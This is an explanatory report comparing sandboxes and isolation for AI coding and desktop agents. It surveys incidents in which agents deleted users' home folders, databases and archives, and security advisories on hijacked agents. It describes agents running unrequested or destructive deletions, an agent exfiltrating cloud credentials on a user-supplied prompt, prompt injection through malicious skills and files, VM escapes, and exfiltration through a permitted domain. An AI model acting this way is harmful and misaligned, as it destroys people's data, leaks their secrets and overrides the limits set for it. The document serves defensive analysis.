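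Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only access is enough for an agent that summarizes the invoices but not for one that renames them. The mode without deletion should stop the agent from removing an invoice, but the agent may still be able to overwrite it with a blank or garbled version.

A link inside the invoices folder can point to a file elsewhere on the computer, such as passwords.txt. Cowork therefore has to determine where a link leads before it checks whether the agent may open the file.

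Cowork's original design also had no program outside the VM with the authority to let a command run unconfined. Claude Code has a program outside its sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead it to run a command unconfined. Anthropic later moved Cowork's control loop and local MCP servers onto the host. The VM still confines the code that the agent runs, but not the MCP servers, so administrators have to decide which servers to trust.

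### Separate computers

On a spare computer, the command finds no passwords.txt because the file was never there. A spare computer doesn't necessarily block uploads, though, so anything the user later copies to it is exposed. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates a Mac mini or a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) as medium isolation. A spare machine at home usually shares a network with the user's other devices, so the agent may be able to reach a shared folder or network drive. The machine also has to be free of the owner's personal files, unlike the Mac Mini that McEachen & Co. tested.

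A cloud PC is a desktop computer that runs in a data center. Microsoft offers these to organizations as Windows 365 for Agents. An agent checks out a virtual Windows PC from a shared pool for each task and returns it afterwards. An administrator creates the pool. According to Microsoft's *Agent session lifecycle*, which dates from the preview, the administrator also chooses the PCs' starting software and which agents may use them. A person can watch the agent's screen and take over.

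The freelancer's home folder isn't on the cloud PC, so reading it fails there too. Whether the upload fails depends on the organization's network rules. Microsoft resets the PC after each session, which removes any malicious software the agent installed and any files it left behind. The reset doesn't undo what the agent did in online accounts.

In *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (November 2026), Microsoft later announced a preview that lets agents on cloud PCs use applications on a company's own servers. It also announced a private preview of cloud PCs that persist for long-running work. Both make agents more useful to businesses, but the first lets agents reach internal records, and the second presumably loses some of the protection of resetting the PC after every task.

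Many users will never set up a separate computer because the agent's maker supplies one. OpenAI runs each Codex cloud task in a container. During setup, the container can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user permits internet access. A command that tries to send data to a stranger therefore can't read those secrets and, by default, can't connect to the internet.

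If a task needs a credential throughout, the credential can instead be kept outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, its sandbox contains only a limited substitute for the user's GitHub credential. When it sends changes to GitHub, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, including whether it goes to the permitted branch (a separate line of work in the project), and only then attaches the real credential. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes other secrets that the agent can use in a session without seeing them. The agent can't leak these credentials, but it can still send bad code to the permitted branch.

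Cowork has also moved in this direction. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that the new version runs its VM in the cloud and gives each session its own sandbox. When the agent needs a file from the user's device, the desktop app handles the request. Cloud sessions can read and write in folders the user has connected, but only while the app is open on that computer. The invoices would therefore remain exposed even though the agent runs in a data center. In July, TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that Anthropic still supported local sessions.

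### The case for isolation

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 2026) called the agent "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". OpenClaw downloads skills written by strangers, reads text written by strangers, and acts on both with its owner's credentials. Microsoft's security researchers advised owners to assume that such an agent will eventually process something malicious, and to put containment and recovery ahead of trying to prevent every attack.

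They thought the right decision for most organizations might be not to use OpenClaw at all. For anyone who still wanted to try it, they recommended a dedicated virtual machine or a separate device, with accounts and data created only for the agent. They also recommended reinstalling it regularly. An attacker might change the agent's saved instructions or scheduled tasks instead of installing recognizable malware, and the agent would then keep following the attacker's instructions after the original message was gone.

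Microsoft supported this advice with public reports of malicious skills and an attack scenario it called plausible, but gave no measurement of how often OpenClaw users come to harm. It also sells many of the monitoring products it recommended, though the main steps don't require them. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, also found OpenClaw's built-in controls limited and told users to be ready to add their own.

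Anthropic's broader argument for limiting an agent's environment applies to well-made agents too. A user may ask for something harmful, the model may do something nobody asked for, or an attacker may hijack it. Training and classifiers make each of these less likely, but they sometimes fail. A limit on the environment works the same way regardless of which problem occurs. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it from there.

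Anthropic's main example resembles the freelancer's command. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the file of Amazon cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so Claude had little reason to treat them as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

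The 25 attempts repeated one prompt, so they are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in general, but they show that a model can reliably carry out a theft when the request looks routine and comes from its user. A sandbox would also have needed the right limits to prevent the theft. With the sandbox's current default settings and manual approval, Claude could have read the credentials, and the proxy would have asked the employee about the unfamiliar server. An employee who had already trusted the email might well have approved the connection. A rule blocking the credential file, or a strict allowlist with the escape hatch turned off, would not have left the decision to the employee.

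OpenAI restricts its own use of Codex in a similar way. *Running Codex safely* describes settings that permit only the read-only and workspace-write modes, so staff can't select full access. The network policy permits expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This suggests that OpenAI considers the limits workable for its own programmers, but they have a security team to maintain the list of destinations, while a freelancer would have to maintain it alone.

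### The boundaries compared

| Boundary | What still gets through | What the user must set up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's process sandbox | Reads of most files, changes to the working folder and added folders, permitted websites, and connected accounts. Built-in tools, local MCP servers and screen control are outside it | Turn it on and list secret files to block. In bypass mode, also set a strict allowlist and turn off the escape hatch |
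| Codex's default process sandbox | Probably reads of most files, changes to the workspace, and connected accounts | Little, apart from installing Bubblewrap on Linux. Add rules for secret files, and turn on the proxy if commands need the network |
| Container | Mounted folders, credentials inside the container, connected accounts, and any website unless a firewall blocks it | Build or download the container, choose the folders to mount and add a firewall |
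| OpenShell | Permitted folders and websites, and connected accounts | Install it and adjust the default rules to the task |
| Cowork's VM on the user's computer | Mounted folders, permitted websites and connected accounts. Local MCP servers are outside it | Choose the folders, how to mount them, and which accounts and MCP servers to connect |
| Spare machine | Everything stored on it, connected accounts, the internet, and perhaps other devices on the home network | Provide the machine, create separate accounts, copy over the needed files and restrict the network |
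| Windows 365 for Agents | Files and applications that the organization supplies, connected accounts, and permitted websites | An administrator creates the pool, assigns agents to it and sets the network rules |
| Session on the vendor's computers | Uploaded files, connected folders and accounts, and permitted websites | Choose what to connect and how much network access to allow |

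## Incident reports of agents deleting users' files

On July 10, 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the technology investor Matt Shumer posted that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He had given it a cleanup task, and no attacker was involved. Other users of Codex and Claude described similar losses over the following months. Their accounts help show how an agent with full access does harm by accident, although most rely on one person's word.

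### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

Shumer was running Codex in Ultra mode, which gives the agent a great deal of autonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent (a second run of the model that takes over part of the job) ran a command to delete his home folder, where a Mac keeps a user's documents, photographs and settings. Shumer stopped the command after most of the files were gone. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that he acknowledged he had been using full access.

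Ticong describes two more cases from the same week. Joey Kudish, a developer, said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. It gave a wrong or incomplete location to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home folder. Bruno Lemos, another developer, lost the contents of a live database. He posted a screenshot of a message from the model saying that it had "mistakenly" run destructive integration tests. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and often empty a database first so that every run starts from the same point.

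Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, responded on July 16 that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened when full access was on and Codex ran without its sandbox or Auto-review. The model then tried to change a setting called $HOME to define a temporary folder, and deleted $HOME by mistake.

Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode with no sandbox. Sottiaux says only that deletions "most commonly" happen this way, which allows for exceptions. Of the three developers, Shumer is the only one Ticong reports as having admitted to using this setup.

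### How a mistake over $HOME deletes everything

HOME is a variable that stores the location of a user's home folder, such as /Users/anna on a Mac. When a command contains $HOME, the shell replaces it with that location before running the command. Many programs also use HOME to find where to save their settings.

A command can change what HOME holds, and programmers sometimes do this on purpose. Suppose the freelancer is called Anna, and her agent needs to try out a program that extracts text from PDFs without disturbing her existing settings. It creates an empty temporary folder and stores that folder's location under HOME. The program then saves its settings there, and afterwards the agent can throw the folder away with this command:

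`rm -rf "$HOME"`

Here rm means remove, r extends the command to everything inside the folder, and f stops it from asking for confirmation. The files do not go to the Trash. The command deletes only a few unneeded files if HOME still holds the temporary location, but it deletes Anna's documents, photographs and keys if HOME holds /Users/anna again.

HOME can easily revert to its old value. For example, an agent may run each command in a new shell, and a change to HOME in one shell is lost when that shell closes. This is only one plausible explanation, since Sottiaux's July statement did not say exactly how the model made the mistake. The command's text is the same whether its effect is harmless or disastrous, so it is hard to judge from the text alone.

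### What a workspace-only sandbox would have stopped

Vaughan argues that with Codex's workspace-write sandbox, the kernel would have blocked Shumer's deletion. This is right for nearly everything in a home folder. If Anna's agent had made the same mistake in that mode, with the invoices folder as its workspace, macOS would have refused to delete her photographs and keys because they are outside that folder. Codex asks for approval to edit files outside the workspace, so whether they were deleted would then have depended on the answer to that request.

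But the invoices would probably have been deleted. They are also in the home folder, rm normally continues when it is refused permission to delete a file, and the sandbox lets commands delete files in the workspace. Auto-review would not have prevented this, because, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a command that can run inside the sandbox runs without review. A programmer could restore a project from its version-control records, which Codex keeps read-only, but Anna has no such records.

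How well the sandbox protects against this mistake therefore depends on the size of the workspace. According to OpenAI, the workspace consists of the folder where Codex starts, plus temporary folders such as /tmp. The sandbox gives little protection to someone who starts Codex in their home folder and allows it to write there.

For Lemos, the network limit would have mattered more than the file limit. If his database was on another machine, a sandbox without network access would have stopped the tests from reaching it. But a developer whose tests need a database has to allow that connection, and the sandbox has no way to check whether a test should empty the database.

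Auto-review alone is a weaker protection because the reviewing model can also misjudge the situation. Vaughan describes a case from April in which an agent was rewriting a project from Python to Go. The agent treated the rewrite as complete enough to clean up, Auto-review approved the deletion, and the user lost the whole project. (Vaughan attributes this to Sol, but OpenAI had not yet released Sol in April, so it was presumably an earlier model.) To judge the deletion correctly, the reviewer needed information about whether the rewrite was finished.

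### OpenAI's fix

OpenAI extended Codex's list of forbidden deletion commands on the day of Sottiaux's statement. He also promised to update the model's standing instructions, steer users toward safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. A detailed post-mortem would follow within days, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

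Two second-hand accounts describe what OpenAI had done by August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on the news site The Decoder, reports that Codex now checks the target of any deletion command before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarizes an explanation by Sottiaux that lists an instruction not to reuse system settings such as $HOME, stricter automatic checks on risky deletions, and additional training. It is unclear whether this explanation was the full post-mortem.

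Renascence also reports that OpenAI closed off a way for full access to be turned on unintentionally. If so, some of the people who lost files may not have chosen full access, which weakens the suggestion that they knowingly accepted the risk. Neither account gives the number of people affected.

Checking the target of each deletion command addresses the $HOME mistake, but an agent can also delete files without writing a deletion command. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) relays a report from a Windows user who asked Codex on August 4 to audit the logs of earlier sessions. Codex wrote a command that had a log file where the shell expects a program, so the shell tried to run the log. The log began with OpenAI's safety instructions, which included `rm -rf $HOME`, in backticks, as an example of what the model must never do. The shell runs any text between backticks as a command, so it ran the example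 and deleted the home folder.

Vaughan argues that this route bypassed the sandbox entirely. That would be surprising, since the sandbox should also confine anything a command starts. Vaughan does not establish whether the sandbox was off or had failed.

### Three losses with Claude

In August, a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* explains that the agent was using a Unix-style shell, in which the Windows folder C:\Users appears as /c/Users. Because the path was unfamiliar, Claude mistook the user's profile folder, the Windows equivalent of a home folder, for a misplaced backup and deleted it to correct the error.

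The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home folder on a development machine later that month, as he recounts in Guillemot (2026), *Bad news*. Agents kept filling his disk with temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable to build a system that would give each agent its own temporary space and clear it later. When he complained that the result was too complicated, Claude began reviewing its design unprompted. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the work passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could cause a deletion to remove files elsewhere. It wrote a script meant to delete only temporary files, then tested it by giving it the home folder to delete, and the script deleted the folder.

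Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer lost 700 GB of files, including a week's work. It attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which probably means that the script used one name for two values. The headline suggests that switching from Fable to an older model may have contributed, but nobody knows whether Fable would have written a better script. Testing the script on a real home folder instead of an empty one was the more avoidable mistake.

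The September case involved Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. A developer had Claude Code repair software for analyzing stock options, which included rebuilding a testing environment. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent had explicit instructions to modify only a test copy. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It deleted about 48,000 live files in 103 seconds and damaged the project's version-control records beyond repair.

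In the profile and junction cases, as in the $HOME case, the agent's command used a name that resolved to an unexpected location. A sandbox can help because it checks a file's actual location when a command tries to delete it. But the sandbox would have allowed the deletion if the test copy and the live files shared one workspace. Both agents also seem to have run directly on Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox isn't available.

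### Photographs, lecture notes and an archive

Agents have also deleted files unrelated to programming. Nick Davidov, a developer, asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. In Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, Davidov describes losing the photographs she had taken over 15 years. A script had deleted a folder called "photos" that the agent mistook for a separate, empty one. The repost *AI apologizes for deleting family photos* adds that Claude had asked permission to delete temporary office files, so Davidov could not have known from that request that the photographs were at risk.

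Even if the script ran in Cowork's virtual machine, that did not protect the photographs, because the agent needed access to their folder for its task. Mounting the folder without permission to delete files would have protected them better.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes on November 4. According to Cross, he had asked Claude to renumber some pages.

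The Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru, India, suffered the most serious loss in these reports. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* follows the account of Udaya Kumar P L, the honorary director of the society's project to record ancient inscriptions. On July 19 he used Claude Code to clear a program's cache of temporary files. The agent wrote a command to empty each cache folder in turn, with a placeholder for the folder's name. Because of a mistake with quotation marks, the shell filled in the placeholder too early, when the name was still blank, so the command was to delete everything on the computer instead of just the contents of a cache folder.

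The command ran in Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux in a lightweight virtual machine that can normally access the PC's Windows drives, so the deletion reached the C: and D: drives. Claude tried to stop the deletion, but a safety classifier twice blocked the attempt as interference with running work. Udaya shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. The society lost roughly 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

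### Losses with a sandbox on

A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reported that everything in a friend's Documents folder on a Mac disappeared on September 22, the day they first used the Codex app. The task was to fill in a spreadsheet. The app was set to ask for approval, and its sandbox limited changes to a Codex folder inside Documents. The user found no command in the session log that would have deleted the documents. Something had changed the Trash five seconds before the first session began.

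The user suspected the app itself. If so, the sandbox could not have helped, because it confines the commands the agent runs, not the app that starts them. The timing could also be a coincidence, and a cloud storage service or a person may have moved the files. OpenAI would need to examine the full log to determine the cause.

In a simpler kind of loss, the agent deletes files inside the folder it is allowed to change, which a workspace-only sandbox permits. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, another forum report, describes a cleanup that should have removed one small temporary folder. The command passed through two shells before reaching the deletion program and seems to have lost its target on the way. The program then deleted the whole workspace.

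Other posts in the first thread show that the problem is older than Sol. A student lost 700 GB after asking GPT-5.4 to delete unnecessary files in one project. Another user had turned on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts, and lost about 240 GB.

The table sets out what is known about the permissions, the recovery and the basis for each account.

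| Case | Permission setting | Recovery | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer's Mac, Codex | Full access | Unclear | Shumer; OpenAI gave a general cause for such cases |
| Kudish's home folder, Codex | Unclear | Restored from backups | Kudish |
| Mythic Society, Claude Code | Unclear, but a classifier was reviewing actions | About 15% of the archive lost for good | Udaya |
| Windows profile folder, Claude | Unclear | Unclear | One Reddit user |
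| 700 GB home folder, Claude | Unclear | Partial, from GitHub, session logs and disk recovery | Guillemot |
| 48,000 files, Claude Code | Unclear | Version history destroyed; no remote backup | The developer, through the press |
| Family photographs, Cowork | Access to the folder, with approval to delete temporary files | Restored from iCloud | Davidov and the agent's own explanation |
| Baude's notes, Claude | Unclear | Restored from Dropbox's version history | Press reports |
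| Documents folder, Codex | Workspace-only sandbox with approvals | No backup | A friend of the owner, citing the session log |

### How far to trust the reports

People choose whether to post about a loss, and the press is more likely to cover a spectacular one. Shumer's post drew 4.5 million views. Someone who lost five files and restored them from a backup has little reason to post about it. Other losses may go unreported because nobody notices them. Vaughan mentions a user whose Codex app lost 417 session records without any warning for about four hours.

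Several published accounts can also come from one post. The AI Incident Database lists four reports for Shumer's case, but these are press and blog coverage of the same events rather than separate investigations. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* is an AI-generated entry based on news articles, and it refers to users "globally" without saying how many. Errors can spread this way. For example, the summary of Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* says that Anthropic operated the coding tool Cursor, which was another company's product that could run Anthropic's models.

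Reports of deleted files often rely on the agent's own explanation of the cause. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reproduces a long apology in which the agent blames a stray character for wiping the C: drive. Such an explanation may be correct, but a model can also produce a convincing one that is wrong. A record of the command is better evidence. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of an earlier deletion on a Mac, which includes the command from the log. The command lists three project folders and then "~/", shorthand for the home folder, so a reader can see why the files disappeared without relying on Claude's opinion.

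Even accurate incident reports can't show how often agents delete users' files, because nobody has published the total number of sessions. Sottiaux called the incidents extremely rare but gave no figures. OpenAI had seen related behavior in tests before release, where it could count the attempts.

The missing total also makes it harder to tell whether full access contributes to the deletions. If most people ran Codex with full access, most accidents would happen under that setting even if it made no difference. The better reason to blame full access is that it removes the operating system's block on deleting files outside the workspace, which would prevent those deletions however often the agent attempted them.

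### Whether backups are enough

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* recommends a robust backup for anyone who gives an agent generous permissions. Some would consider backups a sufficient remedy. Kudish, Baude and a forum user with a home network drive all recovered their files. Backups also cover losses that a sandbox doesn't prevent, such as the deletion of the invoices, and protect against theft and broken disks.

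But some apparent backups don't reliably protect files from deletion. A synchronized folder may copy a deletion to every device. When Davidov looked for the photographs in iCloud, it had already synchronized the new folder arrangement. He saved almost 27,000 files only because Apple's support staff told him how to restore an earlier state. A version control repository on the same disk as the files can be deleted with them, as happened in the junction case. Recovery software can't replace a backup either. The Mythic Society's solid-state drives had already erased the deleted data, so the software found the names of the files but only zeros inside them.

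A backup has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Cross points out that Claude couldn't access Baude's Dropbox history. An agent working in his signed-in browser might have been able to. The backup also has to be recent, since it can't restore work done after the last copy. For a live database, even an hour's gap could mean missing orders or payments.

The Mythic Society has since budgeted about $18,000 for better storage and offline backups. That should protect what remains of the archive, but it can't restore photographs that had no other copies. Backups also can't undo the sending of an email to the wrong client or a file to a stranger.

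## Security reports of hijacked agents and failed isolation

Shumer, Guillemot and the Mythic Society lost files because an agent made a mistake, while security researchers look for harm that someone could cause on purpose. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, and one of them later publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the versions that have it and any fix. Many flaws also get a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Researchers normally demonstrate a failure on a test machine, so an advisory is good evidence that the failure is possible. It isn't evidence of how common the failure is, because nobody knows how many machines attackers have tried, and victims may never notice a theft.

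### OpenClaw's flaws

OpenClaw's gateway, the program that coordinates the agent, has a control page that opens in the owner's browser. In versions before 2026.1.29, a malicious link or website could steal the token that this page used to sign in to the gateway, and an attacker with the token could run commands on the gateway's computer. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. According to the official advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), it affected anyone who had signed in to the control page. Setting OpenClaw to accept connections only from the same computer did not prevent the attack, because it went through the owner's browser.

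The token also let an attacker change OpenClaw's sandbox settings, because the gateway controls the sandbox. An owner who had turned the sandbox on could therefore still have lost its protection.

The developers released a fix on January 30, 2026, three days before the advisory appeared, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The owner must now confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects to it.

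Researchers then reported flaws faster than the developers could easily handle them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15 by the part of the software that failed. The gateway accounted for 121, including seven of critical severity. Another 119 concerned the connections to messaging apps, where OpenClaw often decided whose instructions to follow based on account details that the account holder could change.

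Another 77 advisories concerned OpenClaw's list of permitted commands. OpenClaw compared the text of a command with the list, but the same command can be written in many ways, and some versions got past the check. The $HOME deletions had a similar cause, since the text of a command did not reliably show what it would do.

The container in which OpenClaw can run its tools accounted for 39 advisories, two of them critical. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that OpenClaw never enforced the isolation itself, so the strength of that isolation depended on the Docker configuration. Only 11 advisories concerned the text that reaches the model, where prompt injection happens. The low count doesn't mean prompt injection is rare, because advisories mostly record mistakes in code, and no patch can remove a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions.

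By May 15 OpenClaw had 602 published advisories, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). The project's developers argue that raw counts of reports mislead. Of 109 reports labelled critical, OpenClaw published 14 and closed 95 as invalid, including some that objected to the agent running commands, which is its purpose. The developers have an interest in a low count, but their argument is fair. It doesn't reduce the figure of 602, because that figure includes only published advisories. A larger problem is that any such count leaves out the great harm an agent with its owner's full access can do without a flaw in its code.

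The counts are also a poor way to compare products. OpenClaw's code is public and the project was famous, so it attracted many researchers. An agent with fewer advisories may be safer, or fewer people may have examined it.

A later audit by the security company Trail of Bits was more reassuring. It confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own post. The developers fixed all the flaws they could act on. One lesson was that OpenClaw should keep checking permissions during a long task, so that the agent loses access as soon as the owner withdraws it.

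### Agents exposed to the internet

OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but some owners opened it to the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 instances exposed this way on January 31, 2026 (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). The number had grown from about 1,000 in less than a week.

Other counts differ widely. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 instances between January 27 and February 8. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reports that another company, SecurityScorecard, first found 40,214 and then, by February 12, more than 135,000. Censys confirmed 63,070 on March 31. An article on longform.social attributes the gap between the last two figures to different dates and methods. It adds that thousands of the machines Censys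 found also ran databases, though the scan couldn't show whether these held real data.

Censys observed that most exposed instances still required a token, so not everyone who found one could use it. At least 30% seemed to run on Alibaba's cloud, so many were probably rented servers. An intruder on a rented server could use the owner's connected accounts but could not reach the files on the owner's laptop.

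SecurityScorecard considered 63% of observed OpenClaw instances vulnerable and linked 549 to earlier breach activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Those 549 were not necessarily hijacked, because the link may mean only that the same internet address was involved in an earlier attack. Software updates can't fully solve the problem of exposed agents, because their owners chose to expose them. OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access.

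### Malicious add-ons

An attacker can compromise an agent without exploiting a software flaw if the owner installs a skill containing the attacker's instructions. OpenClaw users get many of their skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills there in early 2026 and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious, according to SC Media. All but six seemed to come from one campaign. Bitdefender separately estimated that about 17% of the skills it analyzed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. These percentages don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill, and a single publisher can raise them by uploading many copies.

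Many of these skills included instructions for the agent to first install another program, which then stole passwords or other secrets from the computer. ClawHub responded by scanning new skills with its own tool and with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.

Unit 42 examined the marketplace again from February to May and found five malicious skills that people could still download. Two installed password-stealing software on Macs, and another hid similar software from the scanners. The other two exploited the agent's role as an assistant. One gave financial advice but always recommended products through links that paid its author. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before they could. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen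 skills.

A sandbox that hides password files would limit what the password stealers could take. It would not prevent biased financial advice. It also would not protect cryptocurrency that the owner had authorized the agent to spend, because the agent would still have authority over the account.

### Attacks through an agent already on the computer

Some malware uses an agent that the victim has already installed. In August 2025, attackers added malicious code to Nx, a popular tool for building software. The code looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and ran any it found with permission prompts turned off and a prompt to search the computer for secrets. It already had the victim's access and could have searched by itself, so the agents probably saved the attackers some programming without giving them any new access.

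A campaign disclosed in August 2026 relied more on agents. Attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, and gave the copies similar names. The copies were harmless at first, so a user who inspected one before installing it then would have found nothing wrong. After many installations, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them away.

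Zenity Labs, which discovered the campaign, counted more than 1.7 million installations of one family of skills, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The figure counts installations rather than people, and Zenity couldn't say how many people had lost anything. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users who had already installed one still have to delete it. Confining the agent would help, because the theft depends on the agent being able to read the credentials and send them out.

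Attackers can also reach an installed agent without using a skill. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0din researchers. Their software project contained no malicious code, so scanning its files would not have revealed the attack. While trying to fix an error in the project, Claude Code ran a command that the researchers had hidden elsewhere, which gave them remote control of the computer.

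### Cowork's virtual machine

An attacker who hijacks an isolated agent also needs a flaw in the isolation to get out. Researchers have found several such flaws, and some of the most serious involve Claude Cowork.

On July 23, 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed that Cowork could escape from its VM on a Mac. One of them was Oren Yomtov, who had found the malicious skills in earlier work for Koi Security. After the researchers connected one folder and sent a short message, the agent read and changed files all over the Mac without a permission prompt. The agent could reach login keys and cloud credentials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

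A flaw in the VM's Linux kernel let the agent gain administrator rights inside the VM. Cowork had given the VM's administrator access to the Mac user's files, so with those rights the agent could reach files outside the chosen folder without breaking the hypervisor. If Cowork had shared only that folder with the VM, the same kernel flaw would have exposed far less.

Accomplish AI estimated that roughly 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on a Mac were at risk, whether or not they were attacked. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The version it released afterwards runs sessions in the cloud by default, which avoids this way into the Mac. People who still ran Cowork locally remained exposed unless they tightened several technical settings themselves, which is a lot to expect from users who may not understand shell commands.

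The security company Armadin found a different problem on Windows. Anthropic's service for passing requests from the desktop app to the VM did not check them thoroughly. Armadin could run commands as the VM's administrator and turn off the network filter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). The commands escaped one session's sandbox into the rest of the VM but did not reach Windows itself.

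Armadin reported this on March 20. Anthropic replied four days later that the finding did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the PC. Anthropic has a point, since such an attacker can usually read the user's files without touching the VM. But a VM may also help an attacker hide. In its May account, Anthropic acknowledges that a company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's VM. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards but can't watch the agent live in the same way. Armadin recommends uninstalling Claude Desktop on computers where nobody needs Cowork.

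Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* describes another flaw that requires an attacker to already have code running on the computer. On Macs, Cowork did not check whether someone had altered the disk image its VM starts from, so an attacker could plant code that would run each time the VM started and could reach the folders the user had shared. Later versions of Claude Desktop fix this.

Anthropic concluded in May that established components such as the hypervisor and seccomp had been reliable, and that its own parts were often the weakest. The Windows service and the unchecked disk image fit that conclusion. The Mac escape fits it only partly, because it also needed a flaw in the Linux kernel, which many more people have examined than Anthropic's own parts.

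### Settings that took effect too early

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a new folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws that could let code run before the user answered. In the simplest case, a project's settings contained a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code read those settings as it started, so the hook ran before the question appeared, presumably with the user's full access. A programmer could be affected just by downloading a stranger's project for review and opening it in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing a project's settings.

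A configuration flaw can also undermine software meant to make an agent safer. NVIDIA offers NemoClaw for running OpenClaw with added protection. Waqas (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents*, reports that NemoClaw's network settings let a malicious website reach Ollama, a program that runs AI models on the user's own computer. The website could then plant lasting instructions in the agent. As with OpenClaw's stolen token, a web page reached a service that the user might have thought was private. Anthropic advises developers to treat connections to such local services as suspiciously as requests from the internet.

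### Data leaving through a permitted channel

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could leave Cowork's VM even though every part of the isolation worked as designed. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork allowed outgoing connections only to certain domains, including Anthropic's own, which Cowork needs to reach its model.

PromptArmor put a malicious file in the folder the user had shared. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy checked only the destination, which was on the permitted list, and let the files through.

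This attack could have exposed the freelancer's invoices even in a sandbox that could connect only to the model's provider. The limit on files would still have protected a password file outside the shared folder, because Claude could upload only what was in that folder.

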